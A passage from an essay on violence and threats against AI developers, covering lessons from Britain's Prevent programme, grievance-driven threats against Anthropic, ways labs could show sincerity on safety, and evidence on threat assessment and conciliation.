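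In 2019 counter-terrorism police in south-east England included the non-violent climate group Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist ideologies for people who work with the young. After the *Guardian* revealed the guide in January 2020, the police withdrew it and admitted an error of judgement. A teacher who followed the guide might have referred a pupil to Prevent for being frightened about the climate, and a similar guide to AI could lead teachers to refer pupils for being frightened about AI.

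The other error was far more serious. Schools referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021 because of his interest in violence. Officials closed his case each time, and in July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. An official review found that they had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. In both cases officials focused too much on beliefs, when looking at conduct would have cleared the climate protesters and kept attention on Rudakubana.

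Nobody has shown convincingly that Prevent reduces terrorism. People who accept mentoring may have been less dangerous to begin with, and attacks are so rare that it would be hard to tell a successful programme from a useless one. According to Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues, reviewers of such programmes in general often complain about the lack of solid data.

### What labs can do about grievances

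Some of the known threats against Anthropic came from people with a complaint about the company, not a fear of extinction. The Oklahoma man who wanted a refund had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app and couldn't reach a human at the company. He later told The San Francisco Standard that the company was right to report him. A staffed complaints desk might have resolved the dispute before he made a threat, and it would be worth having even if it never prevented an attack.

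It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the company is about to kill everyone, because that person wants the company to act as if it believed its own warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when labs warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. The article also suggests, more charitably, that labs are alarmed because they see unreleased models weeks before the public does, but this doesn't explain why they continue development.

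The labs' record is mixed. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge early in 2026. Altman has repeatedly called for an international body to govern AI safety. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* calls the idea sensible but says AI's harms are growing faster than the industry can address them. OpenAI's November proposal for limits on AI's abilities would be better evidence of sincerity if the company adopted a limit that put it at a disadvantage. A lab could publish in advance which test results would make it stop training a model, and let outsiders confirm whether it stopped.

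Some labs already seek outside scrutiny. Anthropic tests its policies with external experts and holds an international certification for how it manages AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures, which won't reassure someone who objects to what the company is building. Evaluators whom the company can't dismiss, and who may publish criticism, would be more convincing. According to Abrams, only 15% of Americans in a survey Anthropic released in June 2026 trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

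Labs should also meet their lawful critics regularly and give protest groups a security contact they can call in confidence. Different people should handle the meetings and the security work, because a campaigner won't speak freely if the person taking notes also keeps the list of persons of interest. Executives who disagree with PauseAI need only answer its questions and say what they will and won't change.

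### Evidence that these measures reduce violence

No study has shown that threat assessment, monitoring or engagement reduces violence against AI developers. The most relevant evidence on threat assessment comes from Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police and mental health staff deal with people obsessed with politicians or the royal family. David James and Frank Farnham (2016) compared the same people before and after the centre intervened, and found that afterwards they sent fewer worrying messages, made fewer worrying approaches and had less contact with the police. But the study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have calmed down anyway, because people come to the centre's attention when their behaviour is at its worst.

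Some evidence also suggests that conciliation can reduce violence. Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) studied Israeli government actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Conciliatory actions were generally linked to fewer later attacks, while repressive ones made no difference or were linked to more. The comparison with AI is loose, because publishing a safety test is a far smaller step for an AI lab than conciliation is for a government in a war over territory.

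Physical protection, such as guards and locked doors, is the simplest measure to justify because it doesn't depend on predicting who will attack and doesn't put lawful critics under suspicion.
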